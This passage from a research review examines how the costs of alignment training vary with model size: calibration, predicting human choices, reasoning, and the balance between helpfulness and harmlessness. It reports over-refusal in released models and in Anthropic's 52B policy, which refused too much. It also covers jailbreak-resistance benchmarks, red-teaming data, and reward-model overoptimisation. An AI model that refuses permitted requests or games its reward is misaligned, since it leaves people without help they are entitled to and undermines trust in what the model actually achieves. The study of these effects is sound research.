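OpenAI's sweep has only three model sizes, and its published scores contain at least one error, since two different summarisation tests have identical results for every model. The sweep still shows that a 175B model can have a large alignment tax. The evidence that this tax grows with size is weaker, because OpenAI could remove most of it by changing the training recipe.

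### Calibration

A model can keep its accuracy while the probabilities it gives to its answers become misleading. A model is calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives a probability of 80%, about 80% are correct. Researchers usually measure the failure with expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into groups by the model's confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps:

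$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, and $N$ is the total number of answers. A model that is 90% confident on every question and right on 60% of them has an ECE of 30 percentage points.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) cites OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 as earlier evidence that alignment training makes models overconfident. Another early result gave more hope that calibration improves with size. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reported that when GPT-4 gave its answers to medical exam questions an average probability of 96%, 93% of them were right, compared with 55% for its predecessor GPT-3.5 at similar confidence. The study did not test either model before and after alignment training, so it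 doesn't measure an alignment tax.

Hu and colleagues compared the base models and released assistants of two families, Google's Gemma-3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, at several sizes. They used MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options. The last column is an addition, explained in the next paragraph.

| Model | Accuracy: base | Accuracy: assistant | ECE: base | ECE: assistant | Assistant's accuracy + ECE |
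|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 11.2 | 14.2 | 7 | 66 | 80 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 27.9 | 29.8 | 2 | 64 | 94 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 42.4 | 39.8 | 2 | 53 | 93 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 49.4 | 47.8 | 4 | 48 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.7 | 28.1 | 6 | 33 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32.1 | 32.8 | 4 | 47 | 80 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.6 | 43.1 | 6 | 45 | 88 |

Calibration got much worse in every pair. In Gemma-3, the damage shrinks from the 4B model upwards, but this seems to be because accuracy rises while average confidence stays about the same. If a model is overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. That sum stays between 93% and 96% for the three larger Gemma-3 assistants, including the 27B, which still gets more than half of the questions wrong. In Qwen2.5, confidence rose faster than accuracy between 1.5B and 3B, so the calibration error also rose.

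Alignment training raised the accuracy of the two small Gemma-3 models by 3.0 and 1.9 points and lowered that of the two large ones by 2.6 and 1.6 points, the reverse of Anthropic's 2022 pattern. These changes are small and specific to the test. On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, the 27B model's accuracy rose from 24.9% to 63.1%.

How much alignment training harms calibration depends at least as much on model family as on size. It raised the ECE of Meta's Llama-3.1 8B by 13 points, from 6 to 19, and that of the similar-sized Qwen2.5 7B by 39. In the newer Qwen3 family, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the assistants were better calibrated than their base models at every size tested, with each of three ways of measuring confidence. Qwen3 may be an exception, since *SupportCal* (2026) still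 describes base models as often better calibrated than assistants, but it shows that alignment training doesn't necessarily damage calibration.

### Why training on rewards inflates confidence

There is a mathematical reason to expect overconfidence from reward-based training in particular. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and from what the model has learned, answer A is correct 70% of the time. Let $q$ be the probability the model gives to A. Training to predict text minimises the expected loss

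$$-0.7 \log q - 0.3 \log (1-q)$$

and this is lowest at $q = 0.7$, so the model does best by giving A its true frequency. Now suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1. The expected reward is

$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

which keeps rising until $q = 1$. The model earns most by always answering A.

The KL penalty limits how far $q$ rises. With the penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its expected reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Starting from 70%, a coefficient of $\beta = 1$ raises the probability of A to about 78%, and $\beta = 0.1$ raises it to about 99%. Maximising reward therefore produces some overconfidence, but in this calculation the amount depends on settings the developer chooses and not on model size.

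*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version trained only to imitate good answers were both better calibrated than a version further trained with DPO, which was badly miscalibrated. The paper also found that the calibration of base models hardly depends on their size, and that even models with 1B parameters or fewer were remarkably well calibrated. Differences in calibration between large and small assistants therefore probably reflect their later training and their accuracy.

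Developers can also repair a model's confidence afterwards. The standard tool, temperature scaling, flattens all of the model's probabilities by one constant without changing which answer ranks first. Choosing the constant normally takes labelled questions, but a base model can stand in for the labels. The constant is then set so that the assistant's probabilities match the base model's on questions where both choose the same answer. With a 12B base model as the reference, *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) cut the ECE of OpenAI's older GPT-4o from 21.2 points to 7.0. Calibration is therefore one of the easier losses to reverse, at least for multiple-choice questions. Hu and colleagues point out that rescaling confidence does not improve the variety or quality of longer text.

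### Predicting what people do

Alignment training rewards answers that people approve of, but people's actual choices may be petty, inconsistent or unfair. That may be why base models predict human behaviour better than assistants do (see the previous section). One study of strategic games reports that this advantage grows with model size.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of base and aligned models from 23 families on 10,050 decisions people had made in multi-round games. In the bargaining game, for example, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value with every round of delay. They gave each model the rules and the history so far, recorded the probabilities it assigned to "accept" and "reject", and correlated these with the person's actual decision.

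Base models won 213 of 235 valid comparisons. Their lead was not due only to prompt format. The aligned models received the chat layout they were trained on and the base models received plain text, but base models still won by 5.0 to 1 when both received plain text and by 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat layout.

| Base model's median lead in correlation | Models under 3B | Models of 14B and over |
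|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Negotiating a price | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Repeated two-choice games | 0.04 | 0.11 |

These size groups pool models from different companies. If the families with many large models also had heavier alignment training, the lead would appear to grow with size even if it stayed constant within each family. The lead is also a difference between two correlations, so it could grow because large base models predict people better, without any extra damage from alignment. The creative-writing study described earlier compared sizes within each family and found instead that the tax shrank as models grew, but it measured a different ability, so both findings could be right.

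Aligned models predicted people's choices better than base models when there were no earlier rounds to take into account. They were more accurate in 57 of 71 comparisons on two-choice games played once and in 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. In the bargaining game, they were more accurate in the first round, by 61 comparisons to 32, but less accurate from the second round on, by 82 to 4. Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment pushes predictions towards how people ought to act, which works when people follow the textbook solution and fails once they begin to retaliate or return favours. In the one-shot games, the aligned models' predictions were indeed closer to the textbook solution, with an average correlation of 0.41 against 0.28 for base models. A general loss of ability would not explain why the same models improved on some games.

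Researchers don't know whether this capability loss persists in the largest models, because companies seldom release the base versions needed for comparison. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) compared models' judgements of how fair or rewarding 121 games would be. It found that OpenAI's GPT-5 matched human judgements less closely than the earlier o3 did, but matched the game-theoretic answers more closely. Without a base model for comparison, nobody can tell how much alignment training contributed to the drop, and GPT-5 may just have become better at game theory.

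### Reasoning, measured at a single size

Safety training can severely damage reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. But the main experiment used only 32B models, so it doesn't show whether the damage grows or shrinks with model size.

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, a version of Alibaba's Qwen 32B assistant that had already been trained in reasoning. That training had made it better at hard problems but had also raised its rate of harmful answers to harmful questions from 16.7% to 60.4%. The researchers then trained it for five passes over 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal, which they made, pairs each harmful question with a short fixed thought and a refusal. SafeChain, from another team, contains long chains of thought.

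| s1.1-32B | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Before safety training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

AIME and MATH500 are mathematics tests, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy on these tests by 30.9 points, leaving the model worse at them than before it learned to reason. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7.1 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the harmful questions. Because the two methods reached such different levels of safety, these results don't show that SafeChain would lose less accuracy at the same level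 of safety.

Two other reasoning models built from the same Qwen model gave similar results with DirectRefusal, losing 15.2 and 14.6 points on GPQA. SafeChain's results varied more. With it, DeepSeek's 32B model lost 1.0 point, and its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. The third model, LIMO, lost 8.1 points, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

A reasoning model that trains on a thousand short, identical thoughts may well learn to think briefly about everything, including mathematics. Huang and colleagues guess that safety data does less harm when it is close to what a model already writes, because SafeChain came from a larger DeepSeek model and harmed the DeepSeek model least. Under both explanations, the harm would come from the choice of training data rather than from safety itself. The safety measure is also rather crude, since it relies on a moderation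 model to judge the answers and treats a question asking for the "f word" in Spanish as harmful.

Later work has focused on reducing this tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes attempts to build better safety reasoning data and a method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models with rewards that a program can check instead of having them imitate safe answers, and reports safer models with no loss of general capability. It counts only drops in reasoning as a tax, so an improvement registers as zero. If such methods hold up, a loss of 30 points at 32B mostly reflects one harsh dataset.

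### Which costs come from the recipe?

One way to find out whether a cost is inherent is to look for a model that has the benefits of alignment training without the cost. Researchers can search for one cheaply by blending a model's parameters from before and after the training:

$$\theta_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

At $\lambda = 0$ this is the earlier model and at $\lambda = 1$ the later one. No further training is needed.

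Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared this blending with other remedies on OpenLLaMA-3B, including stopping early, penalising changes to the parameters and training only a small set of added parameters. They later extended the work to Mistral-7B. Every method that reduced the tax also lowered reward, but at a given reward, blending preserved more capability than nearly all the others. It also beat replaying old pretraining text on two of three benchmarks, even when the replay used four times as much old text as RLHF data. So part of the tax at 3B was avoidable, but some remained under every remedy they tried.

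Their training curves also show that a tax can turn into a bonus, or a bonus into a tax, depending on the point in training. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension declined throughout, while scores on common-sense questions first improved and then fell. Ouyang and colleagues saw something similar when they trained their 1.3B model for twice as long with pretraining text mixed in. The model started above GPT-3 on DROP and SQuADv2 and ended slightly below it. If large models move along such a curve more slowly, an experiment that trains every size for the same number of steps could find a bonus in the large models that would become a tax with longer training.

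At larger sizes, Hu and colleagues found blends that outperformed both of their source models. On MMLU-Pro, the Gemma-3 27B base model scored 49.4% and the assistant 47.8%, while an even blend scored 51.9% with less than half of the assistant's calibration error. The 12B blend also scored more than 4 points above its assistant. The loss of accuracy at these sizes was therefore not an unavoidable result of alignment training. Hu and colleagues argue that blending works better as models grow. This is true in Gemma-3, but in Qwen2.5 the 3B model gained the most on this test, at 5 points, while the 7B model gained under 3.

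Blending also weakens instruction following and safety. The 27B blend of equal parts base model and assistant followed only 51.9% of the instructions in IFEval, a test of explicit requirements such as a minimum length, compared with 80.6% for the assistant. Safety fell more abruptly on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text where higher scores are safer. The Gemma-3 12B base model scored 43.2 and the assistant 86.4, but a blend with only 10% of the base model scored 58.2. That blend lost about two thirds of the safety gain on this test and, on MMLU-Pro, recovered only a fifth of the calibration lost in alignment training.

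## Does the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness ease as models grow?

The conflict does ease for reward models. In Anthropic's 2022 experiments, larger reward models learned to judge both helpfulness and harmlessness from the same data, and gave up less of one to gain the other. The evidence on finished assistants is more mixed. Larger models in a family often refuse fewer harmless requests than smaller ones, but refusal rates tend to differ more between families than within them. How a developer trains a model therefore seems to matter more than the model's size.

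### Teaching one reward model both aims

Bai and colleagues collected helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons differently. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for help with a task and picked the more helpful of two responses. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming) and picked the *more harmful* response. The reward model then learned to score the less harmful one higher.

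The researchers trained reward models on eleven mixtures of this data, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of ten percentage points. Every mixture contained 42,000 comparisons, the number of red-teaming comparisons they had.

The two ends of this range produced the worse-than-chance scores from the first section. A model trained only on helpfulness probably scores below chance on harmlessness because it has learned to prefer the response that does what the user asked, which in a red-teaming conversation is often the harmful one.

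Training on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data let the reward models learn both aims, and the proportions mattered less to larger models. To make the sizes comparable, the researchers divided each accuracy by the best that a model of that size had reached, and they also averaged the accuracy on the two aims. For large models, this average was fairly flat across the middle mixtures and fell steeply when nearly all the data was of one kind, while for small models it rose to a more distinct peak. A large reward model still fails to learn both aims when trained on only one kind of data, but it seems to need fewer examples of the second kind than a small one does.

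Another test kept the data fixed and changed how much the harmlessness comparisons counted:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{helpful}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{harmless}}$$

Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the 13M model and by only 1.5% in the 52B model.

### Recognising the request first

Bai and colleagues suggest that a reward model may, in effect, first classify the request and then score the response by the standard for that kind of request. If so, the conflict would be weaker in larger models because they are better at distinguishing reasonable requests from harmful ones.

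Some simple arithmetic shows why this would help. Suppose half of all requests are harmful, and the right choice is to help with the harmless ones and refuse the rest. A model that can't tell them apart can only follow a fixed rule, such as preferring the helpful response with probability $p$. It is then right on a share $p$ of the harmless requests and $1-p$ of the harmful ones, so its overall accuracy is

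$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

whatever $p$ is. Changing the training mixture only changes $p$, and every point gained on one kind of request is lost on the other. A model that sorts 90% of the requests correctly can be right on 90% of both kinds.

The mixture of harmful and harmless requests in training also matters less when a model is better at telling them apart. When a request is ambiguous, a model will lean towards whatever was common in training. If only a tenth of the training requests are harmful, and the evidence about each request follows a bell curve, a model that sorts 90% of requests correctly under an even mixture would be right on only about 66% of harmful ones. A model that sorts 98% correctly under an even mixture would be right on about 93%. This pattern resembles the flatter curves of Anthropic's large reward models, but that doesn't prove they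 work this way.

A separate experiment in the same paper gives the idea some support. The researchers built a detector that saw no harmful examples and measured how far a model's internal activations for each request lay from those for ordinary helpfulness requests. Using the best layer of the 52B model, the detector ranked a harmful request as more unusual than an ordinary one about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and larger models did better than smaller ones. But ten harmful examples raised the 13M model to 86%, about what the 52B model achieved without any, and raised the 52B model to 94%. Harmful requests are therefore easier to detect from the activations of larger models, but a few harmful examples can make up for a very large difference in size.

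The conflict seems particular to helpfulness and harmlessness. When Bai and colleagues mixed their comparisons with a dataset on summary quality, large reward models did as well on each task as models trained on that task alone.

### A 52B policy that refused too much

Even when a reward model can judge both helpfulness and harmlessness, a policy trained with it may not balance them. Earlier in Anthropic's project, many policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

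To find out why, Bai and colleagues trained a 52B policy against a 52B reward model and tracked its scores on red-teaming and helpfulness prompts separately. The policy's harmlessness score rose to the top end of the range found in the human comparisons, while its helpfulness score stayed well within the usual range. The team concluded that it had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness.

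Harmlessness scores were easier to raise than helpfulness scores. A reply like "I can't answer that" probably scores very well on almost any red-teaming prompt, so the policy only has to learn when to give it. To be helpful, the policy has to do the task well.

The team's data collection made this worse. In red-teaming conversations, crowdworkers picked the more harmful response at each turn and continued from it, so the conversations grew steadily more harmful. Anthropic chose this design so that crowdworkers could fully explore how a model might be tricked. As a result, the comparisons contained plenty of examples of what to avoid but, after the first turn, none of a sophisticated reply to a harmful request. The team would have liked a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the person out of it, which they called "hostage negotiation", but the policy could not learn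 this from their data.

They partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. For future work, they recommended asking crowdworkers to choose the best response instead of the worst.

A larger reward model probably would not have solved this, because reward models of every size were trained on data that lacked examples of good replies. The accuracy tests could not have revealed the problem either, because they measure how well a reward model ranks pairs of responses that people have already compared, while training pushes a policy toward whatever response scores highest. The team reports this analysis only for a 52B policy, so it doesn't show whether smaller policies refused more or less.

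### Over-refusal in released models

Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal or false refusal. Meta's Llama 2 (2023) is the best-known case. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, so no single reward model had to learn both, but the assistants were still very cautious. *SAGE* (2025) found that Llama 2 models stood out for giving few harmful responses and refusing often. It found no apparent trend in safety with model size.

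Newer models refuse far less than older ones of similar size. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tested 16 models on harmless tasks with prompts that assigned them a social identity. On a task about offensive language, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time and the newer, smaller Llama 3 8B refused 23%. In the Qwen1.5 family, the largest model tested (32B) was the only one that refused often, at 17%. The paper concludes that the choice of model matters more than scale. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) likewise found no effect of parameter count on refusals and pointed to developers' safety methods. However, it mostly compared models from different developers, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

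Small models sometimes refuse fewer safe requests than much larger ones from the same developer. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 models on about 1,100 prompts that sound dangerous but that human annotators judged safe to answer. Llama 3.2 1B complied with 78% of them and Llama 3.1 405B with 56%. The paper found no consistent relationship between size and compliance in either the Llama 3 or the Qwen2.5 family.

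A low refusal rate doesn't show good judgement, though. A 1B model may answer a dangerous-sounding question because it failed to detect the apparent danger. To tell whether the conflict has eased, we also need to know how the same model responds to harmful requests.

Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) provide both in *aiXamine*. They ran 46 tests on 121 models under the same conditions. Four of the tests measure over-refusal, nine measure safety, and three measure resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its safety training. All scores run from 0 to 100, and a higher over-refusal score means fewer wrong refusals. The table lists the scores in order of model size.

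| Family and sizes | Over-refusal score | Safety | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3: 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 84.3, 90.0, 93.1, 94.6 | 93.8, 93.2, 92.8, 92.7 | 53.5, 49.2, 49.7, 48.0 |
| Gemma 4: E2B, E4B, 31B | 69.7, 72.3, 85.3 | 97.7, 98.1, 97.4 | 45.6, 52.9, 73.6 |
| Qwen3.5: 0.8B, 2B, 4B, 9B, 27B | 69.0, 72.9, 78.5, 78.7, 79.6 | 94.8, 96.3, 85.2, 86.6, 85.6 | 54.5, 62.8, 98.6, 98.8, 99.5 |
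| Llama 3.1–3.3: 1B, 3B, 8B, 70B | 81.9, 93.8, 90.3, 94.0 | 97.0, 94.3, 96.6, 94.1 | 67.6, 58.3, 55.4, 47.8 |
| gpt-oss: 20B, 120B | 74.5, 72.4 | 97.5, 98.2 | 87.7, 91.9 |

In four of the five families, the largest model refuses fewer harmless requests than the smallest. Gemma 4 is the clearest case of the conflict easing. Its over-refusal score improves by almost 16 points from the smallest model to the largest, while safety barely changes and jailbreak resistance improves a lot. Llama's 70B model also refuses fewer harmless requests than its 1B model, but it is less safe and much easier to jailbreak, so it may just be more willing to answer everything.

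Qwen3.5's results are harder to interpret because its safety score drops by 11 points between 2B and 4B while its jailbreak resistance rises by 36. The 4B model scored 98 or more on seven of the nine safety tests but only 41 and 29 on the other two, which rely on the OpenAI Moderation and Perspective systems. The low average therefore reflects one specific weakness rather than a general willingness to help with harmful requests.

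Model family makes a larger difference than size in most of these comparisons. The 1B Gemma 3 model wrongly refuses requests less often than the 27B Qwen3.5 model and the 120B gpt-oss model. Among the three models between 27B and 31B, over-refusal scores range from 79.6 to 94.6. The same developer can also make different choices at about the same size. Google's Gemma 4 31B scores 9 points lower than its Gemma 3 27B on over-refusal but almost 5 points higher on safety, and it is far more resistant to jailbreaks.

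Model families differ most on OR-Bench, whose prompts come closest to being harmful. Llama 3.3 70B scored 95 on it and gpt-oss-120B scored 15, although both did well on a set of clearly harmless prompts. Within the Qwen3.5 family, going from 4B to 27B raised the OR-Bench score only from 37 to 43.

Deniz and colleagues conclude that above roughly 4B parameters, training strategy rather than size drives a model's safety profile. *aiXamine* (2025), an earlier version of the project, had called size important for avoiding over-refusal, citing two pairs of models where the larger model did better. The later conclusion fits the broader data, but the 4B threshold comes mainly from a score averaged over all nine areas they tested, including privacy and code security. The threshold doesn't fit over-refusal in Gemma 4, where the score improved by 13 points between the E4B and 31B models.

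Across all the models, those that over-refuse less also tend to resist jailbreaks less (a correlation of −0.39) and to score lower on safety (−0.22). These correlations are fairly weak. Squaring them shows that a straight-line relationship would account for 15% of the variation in over-refusal in the first case and 5% in the second. Most of the variation in over-refusal therefore doesn't come from a simple trade-off with safety.

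Size also has no consistent effect on how models word their refusals. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that Qwen3 8B apologised in 14% of its refusals and Qwen3 32B in 61%, while Llama's 8B and 70B models refused in nearly the same style.

### The same training at several sizes

Comparing released models can't completely separate the effects of size and training, because developers may adjust the training for each size. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta prepared different data mixtures for the 8B and 70B models because the 8B models needed a higher proportion of safety data relative to helpfulness data to reach comparable safety.

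This probably puts small models at a disadvantage. *DataRx* (2026) trained three models of 7B to 8B parameters on school mathematics mixed with varying amounts of safety data, and found that safer models generally over-refused more. If a small model needs a larger share of safety data, it may wrongly refuse more requests at the same level of safety. Data quality also mattered, as adding more of one noisy safety dataset made the models less safe.

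Larger models may also learn more from explanations. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) trained models to reflect on whether a request is safe before responding. After this training, larger models in the Llama 2 and Gemma 2 families made fewer false refusals than smaller models in the same family. The paper attributes this to the larger models' stronger reasoning, which would let them make better use of the explanations in the training data.

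The content of safety training examples affects false refusals at every model size tested. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared training responses that contain a statement of refusal with responses that give only the reason a request is problematic. From 2B to 72B parameters, including refusal statements increased false refusals, and giving only the reason produced the fewest, with comparable safety. The reasons were longer on average than the bare refusals, so the researchers also tested one-sentence reasons at the main model sizes. These kept most of the advantage, so length is unlikely to explain it.

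An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows both effects. They trained base models on 12,000 reasoning examples, then repeated the training with about 1,300 examples from FalseReject added. In the table, a model handles a harmless prompt well if it doesn't refuse outright, and a harmful one well if it avoids giving harmful content. The harmful prompts come from AdvBench, a separate test.

| Model | Harmless prompts: reasoning data only | With FalseReject added | Harmful prompts: reasoning data only | With FalseReject added |
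|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 71.4% | 99.6% | 66.9% | 97.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96.7% | 100% | 32.3% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 88.0% | 100% | 43.3% | 99.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 97.3% | 100% | 17.1% | 100% |

With reasoning data alone, the larger model in each family did better on harmless prompts but much worse on harmful ones, so greater size shifted the balance toward helpfulness without easing the conflict. Adding 1,300 examples brought all four models close to 100% on both kinds of prompt and almost eliminated the difference between sizes.

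The scoring makes this look better than it is. The FalseReject examples train a model to answer the safe reading of a question, point out the unsafe reading and urge caution. Zhang and colleagues count such a partial answer as a success on harmless prompts, and also on harmful prompts if it avoids harmful content. A model that gave this kind of guarded answer to everything could therefore score 100% on both without being able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, though such answers may be a good way to handle ambiguous questions.

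When the same researchers trained models on ordinary instruction data instead of reasoning data, the larger models over-refused slightly more. Without the FalseReject examples, Qwen2.5 handled 70% of harmless prompts well at 0.5B and 66% at 7B, while Llama handled 66% well at 1B and 57% at 8B. With the examples, all four models scored at least 95%. The examples helped less on OR-Bench prompts, which another team had written, raising scores from 53% to 77% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 45% to 65% for Llama 3 8B. Whether a larger model refuses more or less therefore depends on what its training data contains.

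### Trade-off curves

All of these results measure each model at a single balance of helpfulness and harmlessness, chosen in training. A fuller comparison would trace a curve for each model size, showing the most helpfulness a model can achieve at each level of harmlessness. If larger models' curves lay further out, they could be both more helpful and more harmless than smaller ones, and this conclusion wouldn't depend on which balance a developer chose.

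Researchers draw such curves mainly to compare training methods. One way to get a curve with little compute is to train one policy for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then blend their parameters in different proportions. *PEO* (2025) found that these blends allow a flexible balance, but always do worse on one aim than the policy trained for it alone. The paper's own method produced a curve with better combinations of the two, and the paper reports that this advantage held across base models and sizes.

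A better method can ease the conflict without a larger model. *PARM* (2025) summarises each trade-off curve by the area it encloses. Its method steers a model as it writes, and the resulting curve enclosed 14.1% more area than that of the previous method, GenARM. The comparison policies in its safety experiment, trained separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, came from a single 7B model.

These experiments show how much a method gains at a given size, not how far the curve moves when only the size changes. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) used models of 125M, 1.5B and 7B parameters, but the two smaller ones were versions of GPT-2 and the largest was Llama 2. The objectives included humour, sentiment and response length as well as harmlessness, and the 125M experiment traded positive sentiment against length. Anthropic's comparison of eleven mixtures did track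 helpfulness and harmlessness across sizes under one recipe, but only in reward models. Its 52B policy refused too often, which suggests that a policy may not strike the same balance as its reward model.

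## How does the size of the reward model affect overoptimisation?

Larger reward models are usually harder to overoptimise. The main evidence comes from OpenAI's 2022 experiments, in which Gao and colleagues found that a policy trained against a larger reward model could move further from its starting point before the gold reward began to fall, and that its gold reward peaked higher. Later experiments mostly found the same effect of size, but they also showed that a reward model can be large, or very accurate on a test set, and still be a poor one to train against.

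### One gold model and many proxies

The gold model, InstructGPT's 6B reward model, scored pairs of responses from a 1.2B policy trained to imitate InstructGPT's demonstrations. It always labelled the higher-scoring response as the preferred one, so the labels contained no noise. The researchers trained each proxy on 90,000 of these pairs and kept 10,000 for testing.

They then optimised the same policy against proxies with 3M to 3B parameters, once with best-of-n sampling and once with PPO. They left out two smaller proxies that barely beat chance. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

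They measured how far the policy had moved by the square root of the KL divergence, $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. Two formulas then describe the gold reward $R$, one for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold reward grows at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that growth turns into decline. Each method has its own values, fitted to the data. This $\beta$ is not the strength of the KL penalty, which earlier formulas also called $\beta$.

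Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying different shapes rather than deriving them from theory, so a good fit alone would be weak evidence for them. The best-of-n formula has stronger support, because they chose it when they had data for only up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it can't be right at the very start of training, but a version without this flaw predicted later results worse.

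In best-of-n sampling, both coefficients change smoothly with the proxy's size, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count, and $\beta$ falls as the proxy grows. In reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fits every proxy size, and only $\beta$ falls. A larger proxy therefore delays the decline under both methods.

### Where the gold reward peaks

The formulas also give the point at which more optimisation starts to do harm. For best-of-n sampling, the slope of the gold reward is

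$$\frac{dR}{dd} = \alpha - 2\beta d$$

which is zero at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Putting that distance back into the formula gives the peak:

$$R = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}\left(\alpha - \frac{\alpha}{2}\right) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

The gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, $d = \alpha/\beta$. (One caption in the paper mistakenly gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score rather than the distance at which it occurs.)

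For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$. It is zero when $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$, so the peak lies at

$$d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R = d\,\big(\alpha - (\alpha - \beta)\big) = \beta d$$

Some invented numbers show what a lower $\beta$ does in best-of-n sampling. Both reward models in the table have $\alpha = 1$.

| Invented reward model | Distance at peak | KL divergence at peak | Gold reward at peak | Gold reward at $d = 5$ |
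|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 0.2$ | 2.5 | 6.25 nats | 1.25 | 0 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 5 | 25 nats | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Halving $\beta$ doubles both the peak gain and the distance at which it occurs. At $d = 5$, the gain from the first reward model has fallen back to zero, while the gain from the second is at its peak.

Nobody would reach the second peak by sampling, however, because a divergence of 25 nats would take about 200 billion samples, compared with about 1,400 for 6.25 nats. A developer limited to 1,400 samples would see a smaller benefit from the better reward model, which would raise the gold reward from about 1.25 to about 1.9.

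The peak in reinforcement learning is more sensitive to $\beta$, because $\beta$ appears in an exponent. With $\alpha = 1$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from $d = 2.7$ to $d = 4.5$ and raises the gold reward there from 1.36 to 1.79. So a modest improvement in the reward model can allow much longer training.

A larger reward model changes the curve of gold reward against how far the policy has moved, but a KL penalty only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve. Gao and colleagues tested the penalty with a 1.2B policy and a 1.2B reward model, and found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the strength of the penalty. They warn that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

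### Noise and unfamiliar responses

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. Gao and colleagues connect the two coefficients to two forms of the law.

The regressional form comes from noise. Suppose the proxy score is the gold reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both averaging zero and both following a bell curve. Among responses with a proxy score of $\hat{x}$, the average gold reward is then

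$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{x}] = \hat{x}\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise varies as much as the true reward, each extra point of proxy score adds only half a point of gold reward. If the noise has a quarter of the true reward's variance, each point adds 0.8. The gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls, so this form of the law can't explain the peak. The researchers link this form to $\alpha$. The proxy score grows roughly linearly with $d$, and the amount by which $\alpha$ is below that line's slope indicates how much of the optimisation goes into selecting noise.

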